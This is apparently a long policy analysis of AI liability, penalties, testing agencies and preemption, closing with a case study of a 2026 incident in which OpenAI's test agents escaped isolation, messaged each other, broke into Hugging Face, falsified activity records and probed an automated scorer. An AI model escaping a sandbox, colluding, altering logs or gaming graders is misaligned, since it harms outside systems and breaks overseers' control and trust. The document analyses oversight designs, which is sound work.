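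Very large fines for small mistakes would also cause legal problems. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court interprets as fines grossly disproportionate to the offence. A workable scale would keep the $1 million maximum for a late or incomplete document, and allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for hiding an incident, breaking a safety rule or defying a stop order.

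### What a victim has to prove

Fines go to the government, while liability lets people harmed by a company sue it for compensation. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

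The usual claim is negligence. The victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises, as Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, an account of a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus. American judges sometimes express the test for a reasonable precaution as a formula. A company is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

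where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it would reduce the probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss.

Suppose monitoring a company's agents costs $2 million a year and would prevent a 1% annual chance of $500 million in damage. The expected saving is $5 million a year, so a company that didn't monitor them would be negligent. If monitoring cost $8 million, the company could reasonably do without it, and a victim would get no compensation.

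Under strict liability, the company would pay in both cases. The law already applies this standard to activities such as storing toxic chemicals. An editorial in DT Next, *Product liability*, compares a dangerous AI system to a pet tiger, whose owner has to pay if it bites someone, no matter how carefully they guarded it. Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in the editorial, notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Many states dropped it as flying became safer, and they could do the same for AI.

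Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to define for a technology with few settled practices. But the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose one kind of cyberattack rises from 100 cases a year to 150 after a company releases a new model. The model probably caused about a third of the 150, so no victim could show from those figures alone that it more likely than not caused the attack on them. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, compares such problems to lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances, according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. A legislature could let each victim in this example recover a third of their loss.

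Causation is easier to prove when a developer's logs record its own agent breaking into a computer, but the victim may then struggle to show an injury that negligence law covers. The losses are often just money and staff time, and many American courts reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

### Who may sue, and whom

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Plaintiffs could rely on negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect, as the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) explains. Private parties could sue even if an attorney general had political reasons not to.

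Developers and their customers can also blame each other. One large AI provider has changed its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a contract can decide which company finally pays, but it generally can't stop an outsider from suing either. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would make a developer and a customer jointly liable if both contributed to the harm, so the victim could collect the full amount from whichever had the money. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limited liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

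California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although other defences remain, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to the National Law Review, the draft would create a federal right to sue a developer whose AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, and would leave state law in place. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

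The test is attractive because it uses existing rules. A person who opened a stranger's private files without permission would usually be breaking the law, so if the operator of the Australian Medicare portal could show harm, it might have a claim over what OpenAI's agent did in June. Nobody would have to prove which precaution OpenAI should have taken.

The test is harder to apply when the law depends on what someone intended. For example, the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access without authorisation, and a court can't easily decide what an agent intended. The final text could avoid this problem by making the test whether the act would be unlawful if done by a person who knew everything recorded in the agent's logs.

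The CLAIM Act also seems better suited to harm caused by AI agents than to harm that follows from a model's advice. A model might explain a laboratory technique to someone who later misuses it, but a human teacher who gave the same explanation in good faith might have done nothing unlawful. A legislature would need to create a separate duty of care to cover such cases.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the argument would therefore be about OpenAI's safeguards, whereas under the CLAIM Act it would mostly be about what the agents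 did. The Hawley–Murphy bill also includes criminal liability, which makes its fault requirement more important. The panellists in Keith's account warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

### Does following the rules protect a company?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets specified conditions. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Khan says this states a position without setting a standard. She writes that a working clause has to specify the standard of care, who can sue, and whether compliance is a safe harbour or only evidence of care. She adds that the blueprint bases accountability on how severe the harm is, whereas liability usually depends on how the defendant behaved. A company could therefore act recklessly and escape accountability under the blueprint's principle because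 the damage was moderate.

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Federal law sometimes gives companies stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed a medical device in detail before granting it premarket approval, and the Supreme Court held that the approval blocked most state lawsuits over the device's safety.

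That argument doesn't work for a law like SB 53, under which the developer writes its own safety framework. If complying with the framework were a complete defence, the developer could set the terms of its own immunity. The ordinary rule is better until an agency sets the standards and officials test against them. Even then, a developer should lose any protection if it withheld information from the testers or learned of a new danger after release. A developer that breaks a safety rule should have to prove that the violation did not cause the harm.

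### Insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant can't pay, so a legislature could require developers to carry insurance. The panel that Keith covered discussed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. Under it, the owner of each American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage.

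Insurance can also improve safety. In the nineteenth century, insurers began inspecting the steam boilers they covered because they had to pay for explosions. An AI insurer could charge a company less if its agents did not have unrestricted internet access.

Lorica doubts that the market would work, because insurers have little historical data for pricing risks that are already hard to measure. If the annual chance of a $10 billion incident is between 0.1% and 2%, the premium before expenses should be between $10 million and $200 million. A company that paid $10 million when the right premium was $200 million would be getting a large subsidy for a dangerous activity.

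Pooling would also be weaker than in nuclear power. There are more than 90 American reactors but only about five frontier developers, and Keith reports that the developers' systems may share vulnerabilities. Mandatory cover of perhaps $1 billion would still be useful for break-ins and other ordinary incidents, but it would not pay for a catastrophe.

### Can lawsuits replace advance controls?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability is a weak deterrent when a company can't pay for all the harm it may cause. If a developer with $20 billion in assets has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, society should be willing to spend up to $200 million to remove the risk. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million, and fear of lawsuits would not persuade it to spend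 more than that.

As a partial answer, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. If an escape did $1 million in damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, the court would add $100 million, so the company would pay for the risk while it still could. However, judges would have to estimate that probability. The punitive award in this example would also be 100 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

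The second difficulty is that money can't repair some harms. A court can award damages for a death, as courts do after car accidents, but the payment doesn't restore the life. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, even a company able to pay every claim would compensate only the survivors. In the worst cases, there might be no functioning court. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't restrain executives who believe the disaster won't happen. These are good reasons to require developers to test for and guard against biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control before releasing a model.

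A strong argument for liability is that a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, whereas a court can wait to see what went wrong. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a software package manager as a message board, according to an account reported by Keith. An agency probably would not have written a rule against that the year before. Strict liability would have given OpenAI a reason to look for such channels without anyone having to list them. Negligence law has less of this advantage because a judge or jury must still decide what the company should have foreseen.

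The reply works best for harms that can be paid for and easily traced, which so far include most known break-ins by AI agents. Even then, victims can sue only if they learn of the harm, which took 84 days in the Medicare case.

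## Staff, money and the order of construction

Controls that apply before a model causes harm need officials to run them, and the United States government employs few people who could. CAISI, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Requiring those tests by law would take several times as much money, along with staff who are hard to hire and test methods that nobody has finished. Whoever drafts the law therefore has to decide which of these to put in place first.

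### What the testing offices have

Even the $10 million is a maximum, because Congress's explanatory statement for 2026 set aside "up to" that amount, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. A $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

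Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times that total and more than three times the staff. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, which matches the institute's own figure of £66 million a year. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, though many of them work on research funding and industrial policy rather than supervising frontier models.

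The difference shows in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their summer models, which list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI has good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, but it has had little stability. In April the White House removed a new director after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is now also acting director. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

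CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though this summer's bills and budget papers use the old name. In October, the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into White House offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, but it could also make it easier to suppress an unwelcome test result.

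Three larger budgets for CAISI are under discussion. H.R. 9363, a House bill to make the center permanent, would give it $20 million a year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise its budget to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October. That increase would use all the extra AI money in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which proposes cuts to most of the agency's other research. Khan interprets the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, as providing roughly $100 million a year.

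Obernolte told a House hearing that the amount needed would be "closer to $100 million a year". He had offered an amendment to put that figure in H.R. 9363 but withdrew it. Transformer explains that House appropriators had set a $20 million ceiling. A bill that authorised $100 million would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

President Trump would find it harder to veto a government funding bill than a safety law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests putting CAISI's money in a funding bill. The agency could then start hiring before Congress agreed on what it should enforce.

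### Hiring and secure computers

Khan thinks the main constraint at $100 million would be a shortage of experts rather than computing power. Testing a finished model takes far less computation than training one, but the people who know how to test it can work for the companies that make it instead. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that.

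OpenAI's blueprint proposes hiring rules like those of CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor programme, so that CAISI could recruit quickly and pay competitively. Khan says such rules speed up hiring but don't solve the pay gap. Congress addressed a similar problem in finance by letting the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators set their own, higher pay scales. Congress could give an AI agency the same power, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

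Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, prefers "tours of duty", in which specialists join the government for a limited time. These would suit people who want to do public service without giving up an industry career, but they conflict with cooling-off rules. Few engineers would leave OpenAI for a year at the agency if they then could not work for any frontier developer for two years, because they would lose three years of industry pay.

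California's AB 1405 sets a narrower rule for private auditors. A firm may not assign someone to audit a subject they were responsible for at the audited company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An agency could apply the same rule to temporary staff. During those 12 months, a former OpenAI engineer could test Google's models or write test software for everyone. The two-year ban on leaving for industry could then apply only to senior officials and to examiners who see a developer's secrets. Khan criticises the blueprint for proposing to hire from the companies without mentioning any of these safeguards.

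Setting up classified computing also takes time. Officials may want to ask a model questions that would themselves help a weapon-maker, so they need a computer system that is cleared for classified information and powerful enough to run a frontier model. The blueprint suggests building one, sharing another agency's, or renting one from a commercial provider. Khan calls this a considerable procurement and security project. CAISI's staff would also need clearances, and the intelligence agencies would need an agreed way to pass material to a civilian office.

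Sharing the Department of Energy's computers would probably be the quickest option. The department already has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there. An agreement letting CAISI use the department's machines would provide much of the benefit of that move without a reorganisation.

### How many evaluations at once

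A simple formula gives the number of evaluations an agency has to run at the same time:

evaluations under way = releases per month × months per evaluation.

If companies release nine covered models a month and each evaluation takes 30 days, the agency will be running nine evaluations at once. If each takes 90 days, it will be running 27.

Nine is only an illustration. The true figure is uncertain because developers post model reports on their own websites, and the laws in force do not require a public list of covered releases. If five developers each released four models a year, there would be fewer than two releases a month. But Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. If each was trained with enough computation to count, and the other four developers released models at the same pace, there would be about 17 a month. A law could establish the true figure cheaply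 by requiring developers to notify the agency of each covered release from the day of enactment.

NIST's figures allow a rough estimate of the work's cost. Its AI programmes have $56 million and the equivalent of 82 full-time staff this year, or about $683,000 per person, including equipment and outside contracts. The table applies that cost per person to three possible budgets, assuming that each evaluation needs six full-time people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

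| Annual budget | Staff | Evaluations at once | Models a month at 30 days each | Models a month at 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 15 | 2 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| $28 million | 41 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| $100 million | 146 | 24 | 24 | 8 |

Running nine 30-day evaluations at once would take 54 people and about $37 million a year, more than NIST planned for. With NIST's $28 million, the agency would fall three models further behind every month. Under OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer release a model when CAISI misses its deadline, about a third of the models would reach the public without a completed test.

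The figures overstate what every budget could support, because they leave nobody to write standards, manage the office or read incident reports. Better pay would also reduce the number of staff a given budget could fund. If it added $200,000 to the cost of each person, $100 million would pay for 113 people and 18 simultaneous evaluations.

An agency can reduce its workload as well as hire more staff. The blueprint sensibly calls for clear thresholds to determine when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. If three of Google's four models were smaller versions of the first, one full evaluation and three short checks might be enough.

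### What has to come first

Most parts of a regulatory regime depend on earlier work. Officials cannot choose a test until they have defined the danger it should measure, and they cannot train assessors to run a test that does not exist. Compulsory testing needs both tests and assessors, and the power to refuse a release because of a test result has to come last.

Khan found that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out many of these earlier steps, but it would make testing compulsory only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". It doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI was ready or set a deadline for that decision, so an administration that disliked the rule could delay it indefinitely.

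| Duty or power | What it needs first | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, model reports, whistleblower protection | A definition of who is covered and an office to receive documents | Within about three months |
| Incident reports | The same, and an interim definition of an incident in the statute | Within about three months |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Training dates, usage logs and a few examiners | Within about six months |
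| Emergency order | An office, a court and evidence of danger | As soon as the office opens |
| Annual audits | Written criteria and qualified auditors | One to two years |
| Compulsory weapons and cyber tests | Chosen tests, cleared staff and secure computers | One to two years |
| Routine approval or refusal based on those tests | Agreed thresholds and a working testing programme | After compulsory testing |
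| The same for loss of control | A test that nobody has yet | No date is realistic |

The dates are estimates, but there is good evidence for the first row. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. Its framework, reporting and whistleblower duties all began that day (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Khan considers whistleblower protection among the easiest parts to legislate, because Congress can adapt the laws it passed after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis.

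Auditors take longer to put in place. Laws that Newsom signed in September bar unregistered auditors from covered work in California from 1 January 2029. He then ordered some of the deadlines moved forward by about a year, according to Mondaq. The profession is still young. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

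Some of the steps can overlap. Suppose definitions take six months, test methods another 12, and recruiting, clearing and training the assessors 12 more. If the agency took these steps one at a time, compulsory testing would begin after 30 months. If it started recruiting on the first day, the new staff could help to develop the methods, and testing could begin after 18 months. This is the best argument for funding CAISI before Congress has settled the rest of the law. Khan cautions that agencies often underdeliver when they must build several new functions at once. It would be safer to begin with cyber tests, which are the most developed, than to start with a programme for every risk.

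An emergency order can come earlier than routine refusal because it does not always depend on a test. If a model has broken into an outside company's computers, the logs are enough evidence for a judge to extend a two-week order. A decision to keep a well-behaved model off the market, however, needs a result that other testers can reproduce.

### When should federal law displace state law?

The order matters most for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence that takes effect at once, while the federal standards meant to replace them may take years. If preemption comes first, neither set of rules applies until the federal standards take effect.

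Suppose a federal law displaced the state safety laws on 1 March 2027 and gave an agency 180 days to decide what a safety framework must contain. California could no longer enforce its framework requirement after 1 March, and the federal requirement would begin on 28 August at the earliest. Between those dates, a company could withdraw its framework without breaking any rule. The agency might also be late, as CISA still is with its rule on cyber incidents.

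Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case, because a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train another for Illinois. BSA (2026), the software industry's trade group, proposes that when Congress regulates a specific AI issue, its rules should displace state laws only on that issue. The White House goes further in its March recommendations, quoted by the Free State Foundation (2026), asking Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set one standard, "not fifty discordant ones". R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* argues, on free-market grounds, that states are writing confusing rules for what is really interstate commerce.

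Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thinks a federal framework helps only if it overrides state law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he argues that because a bill has to get past Trump's veto, the new Congress has an opening for a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns. He may be right about what Trump would sign, but a light federal law that displaced stricter state ones could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

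The complaint about 50 different sets of rules has been weak so far for frontier safety, because only three states have frontier safety laws and they largely copy one another. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the states are more likely to create a national standard in practice than a patchwork, and reports that more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override their laws. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that the case for federal regulation was strongest in model development, but that displacing all state AI laws was probably unnecessary and no single state was about to set national policy. That last finding may not hold, because California is considering limits on how companies use AI to build AI. Several of the main developers are based there, so its legislature could affect the pace of research for everyone.

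Most Democrats who want a federal law want it to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Trahan has been reworking July's FRONTIER Act to do this. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise.

A federal minimum mostly closes the gap in timing by itself, since no state duty can be weaker than a federal duty that does not exist yet. Its supporters could make more of this advantage. However, it can be hard to decide which of two rules is stricter. Under the July bill, a licensed private verifier would continuously assess very large developers, while Illinois requires an annual audit that covers somewhat different things. A court could spend years comparing them. It would be simpler to let a state duty survive unless a company cannot obey both it and the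 federal duty.

Even a Congress that wants one national rule can avoid the gap. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, states may keep regulating a workplace hazard for as long as no federal standard on it is in effect. The following text applies that idea to frontier developers:

1. A state duty on frontier safety stays in force until a federal rule on the same duty has taken effect. If a court suspends the federal rule, the state duty revives.
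2. Cases that a state has already filed continue under the law that applied when the company acted.
3. Compulsory federal testing begins when the Government Accountability Office certifies that the agency can evaluate the previous year's average number of covered releases.
4. If that has not happened within 24 months, each developer must have its models tested by a registered evaluator that the agency selects.

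Clause 1 would work with either a minimum or a single rule. Clause 2 addresses a real situation, because California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Clause 3 has somebody outside the administration judge whether the testers are ready, which the blueprint omits.

Congress probably won't settle this soon. Wiblin hears that preemption is effectively ruled out until the new Congress meets. The Institute for Law & AI expects that preemption will have a chance only if it comes with real federal policy. That would be better than preemption alone, but it could still create the gap, because preemption would take effect immediately while the federal protections waited for an agency to act.

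### What California needed besides a statute

California has gone furthest in putting such a law into practice. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe its law, SB 53, as "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues think this approach suits a fast-changing technology, because legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed.

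California's statute relies mostly on trusting developers. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state still has to strengthen the supply of evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Officials also have to settle which companies are covered and how detailed their safety frameworks must be. They warn that these early choices will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years. Because noticing that a test is missing from a framework takes technical training, this is a reason to hire technical staff before the first documents arrive.

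Newsom has since proposed going much further. On 18 November he released expert recommendations under which the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Developers would face independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not law, but the legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them.

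The same order of construction applies in California. Testing at every stage would need evaluators, and the state's register of auditors is not yet running. The emergency power could start sooner. A cap could too, if the state defined it as a share of each company's computing power, because an auditor could check that from records without measuring how dangerous a model is.

Wiblin thinks such limits need to be in place within three to nine months, because he believes AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by next summer. Others expect this to take much longer. If Wiblin is right, test methods and trained assessors will not be ready in time, and California would have to rely on the few rules that need neither.

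## One incident run through three designs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, so we can ask what officials would have known and could have ordered under different laws. This exercise relies on hindsight and assumes that each law was already in force and the agency enforcing it was fully staffed. It cannot show that any of the laws would have prevented the attack.

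### The attack

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in an isolated environment. The agents got out, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

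An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, whose main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

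| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
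| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
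| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

### Three complete regimes

In the tables below, "new" marks wording that isn't in any existing law or proposal. The first regime relies on disclosure and incident reports. It combines California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy) with New York's RAISE Act (as published by the New York State Senate).

| Question | Disclosure regime | Taken from |
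|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Both laws |
| Who oversees? | An office in the state's financial regulator, with power to write rules | RAISE Act |
| What standard applies? | The developer's own published safety framework | Both laws |
| What must developers report? | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred; summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months | RAISE Act |
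| Who inspects? | Nobody | SB 53 |
| Who can stop what? | Nobody can stop a model | SB 53 |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; the attorney general sues | RAISE Act |
| What staff, and from what date? | Ten technical staff, paid for by developers, from 1 January 2026 | Funding from the RAISE Act; date from SB 53; number new |

The second regime adds a compulsory government test before release, without any power to block the model. It mostly follows OpenAI's federal blueprint.

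| Question | Testing regime | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The same developers | State laws |
| Who oversees? | CAISI | Blueprint |
| What standard applies? | CAISI tests for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines and recommends safeguards | Blueprint and SB 53 |
| What must developers report? | Each new model, 30 days before release; CAISI's findings and their own response, in public; incidents, as under the disclosure regime | Blueprint and RAISE Act; 30 days new |
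| Who inspects? | CAISI tests each model before release; an auditor visits every year | Blueprint |
| Who can stop what? | Nobody; the developer may release the model when the 30 days end | Blueprint |
| What are the penalties? | The same as under the disclosure regime | RAISE Act |
| What staff, and from what date? | $100 million a year for CAISI, from 1 January 2026 | Great American AI Act, as Khan reads it; date new |

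The third regime puts examiners inside the developer and gives an agency power to act on what they find.

| Question | Examiner regime | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The same developers, for all models in training, under test, in internal use or on sale | State laws and Amodei's principles; models under test new |
| Who oversees? | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | New, though the FRONTIER Act has a similar official |
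| What standard applies? | No material risk of catastrophic harm, and required safeguards in place, including blocks on unauthorised connections | Harm from SB 53; the rest new |
| What must developers report? | Any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system, to the Office and the system's owner, within 72 hours of when they learned of it or should have | New, based on LawAI's ideas |
| Who inspects? | Six resident examiners at each developer, with the same access as its risk staff | Nuclear inspection rule and METR's terms at Anthropic |
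| Who can stop what? | The Office can halt tests, training, internal use or release for 14 days, and a judge can extend the order | Amodei's principles; halting tests and the time limit new |
| What are the penalties? | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | EU AI Act |
| What staff, and from what date? | 30 examiners for five developers, funded by a levy, from 1 January 2026 | Levy from bank and nuclear regulation; number and date new |

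### Under the disclosure regime

The regulator probably would not have received a report before or after the attack. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to The Record, Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. No one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion.

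The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Each part of that definition requires a judgement. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) said in July that public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that they had. The agents researched how to alter records of their own activity, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained some successful, small-scale falsification.

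That still doesn't settle whether the agents deceived OpenAI, because their target was an automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. A lawyer could argue either that the scorer was part of the company's monitoring or that cheating on a test differs from deceiving the people who set it.

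The definition also excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this excludes the July test. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment. Their reading fits the statute better, since "this behavior" refers to deception, not hacking. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they consider the hardest part to satisfy.

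On 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and METR published most of the evidence about deception 16 days later. A reporting duty should produce that evidence, as Arnold and Llerena argue, so it makes little sense for the duty to depend on already having it.

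If OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that the attack was reportable, its short report would have been due within 72 hours, by 23 July, two days after the company told the public. Officials would not necessarily have learned more from that report or the quarterly summary than from OpenAI's public statement. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether to stop the tests, when to restart them and whom to let investigate.

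The disclosure regime could have made a large difference with a better reporting trigger, even without a power to stop anything. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create material on the platform. If the regime had contained the examiner regime's reporting rule, and reasonable monitoring would have revealed the activity the same day, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face by 29 May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May episode was connected to the attack, but Hugging Face could have used the warning to look for similar activity.

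### Under the testing regime

CAISI would not have tested the research model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. The duty to submit a model would depend on SB 53's definition of "deploy", which excludes purely internal use, however dangerous the model is.

The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as the think tank cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, so the Act could apply to its part in the attack. Somebody would have to judge whether the Act also covers an internal test of a version with fewer safeguards.

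CAISI would have tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could have found that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI was already measuring that. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed what hundreds of agents would do once they found a way to communicate. CAISI could have recommended stronger isolation for future tests, and OpenAI could have refused if it published its reasons.

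The testing regime might even increase the danger, because the attack began during the sort of test developers run before releasing a model. A law that requires more of these tests should also require developers to run them safely. Extending the testing duty to models in "extensive" internal use wouldn't solve this, because only a small number of OpenAI employees used the research model and the agents escaped during the test itself.

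### Under the examiner regime

Examiners might have heard about the unauthorised internet access in late May, when OpenAI's internal team noticed it. But an examiner with access to a company's systems may not look at the right records, and a colleague may not mention the problem.

The alert on 27 June would have given them a clearer opportunity. OpenAI's on-call staff had linked the activity to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages and get past network restrictions. An examiner could have disagreed with the staff's advice to let the test continue, and the Office could have ordered a halt because a required safeguard had failed. However, a 14-day order issued that day would have expired on 11 July, the day the attack began, unless a judge extended it.

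By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, since agents had taken control of the service. An order issued then would have lasted until 19 July, well after the attack ended. But OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and would probably have argued that it was safe to resume. If the examiners had agreed, the tests could have restarted on 7 July, as they actually did. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

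After the tests resumed and the agents reached the internet on 8 July, examiners would have had three days to notice and stop them. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. Without that system at the time, the examiners would have needed to find the messages themselves.

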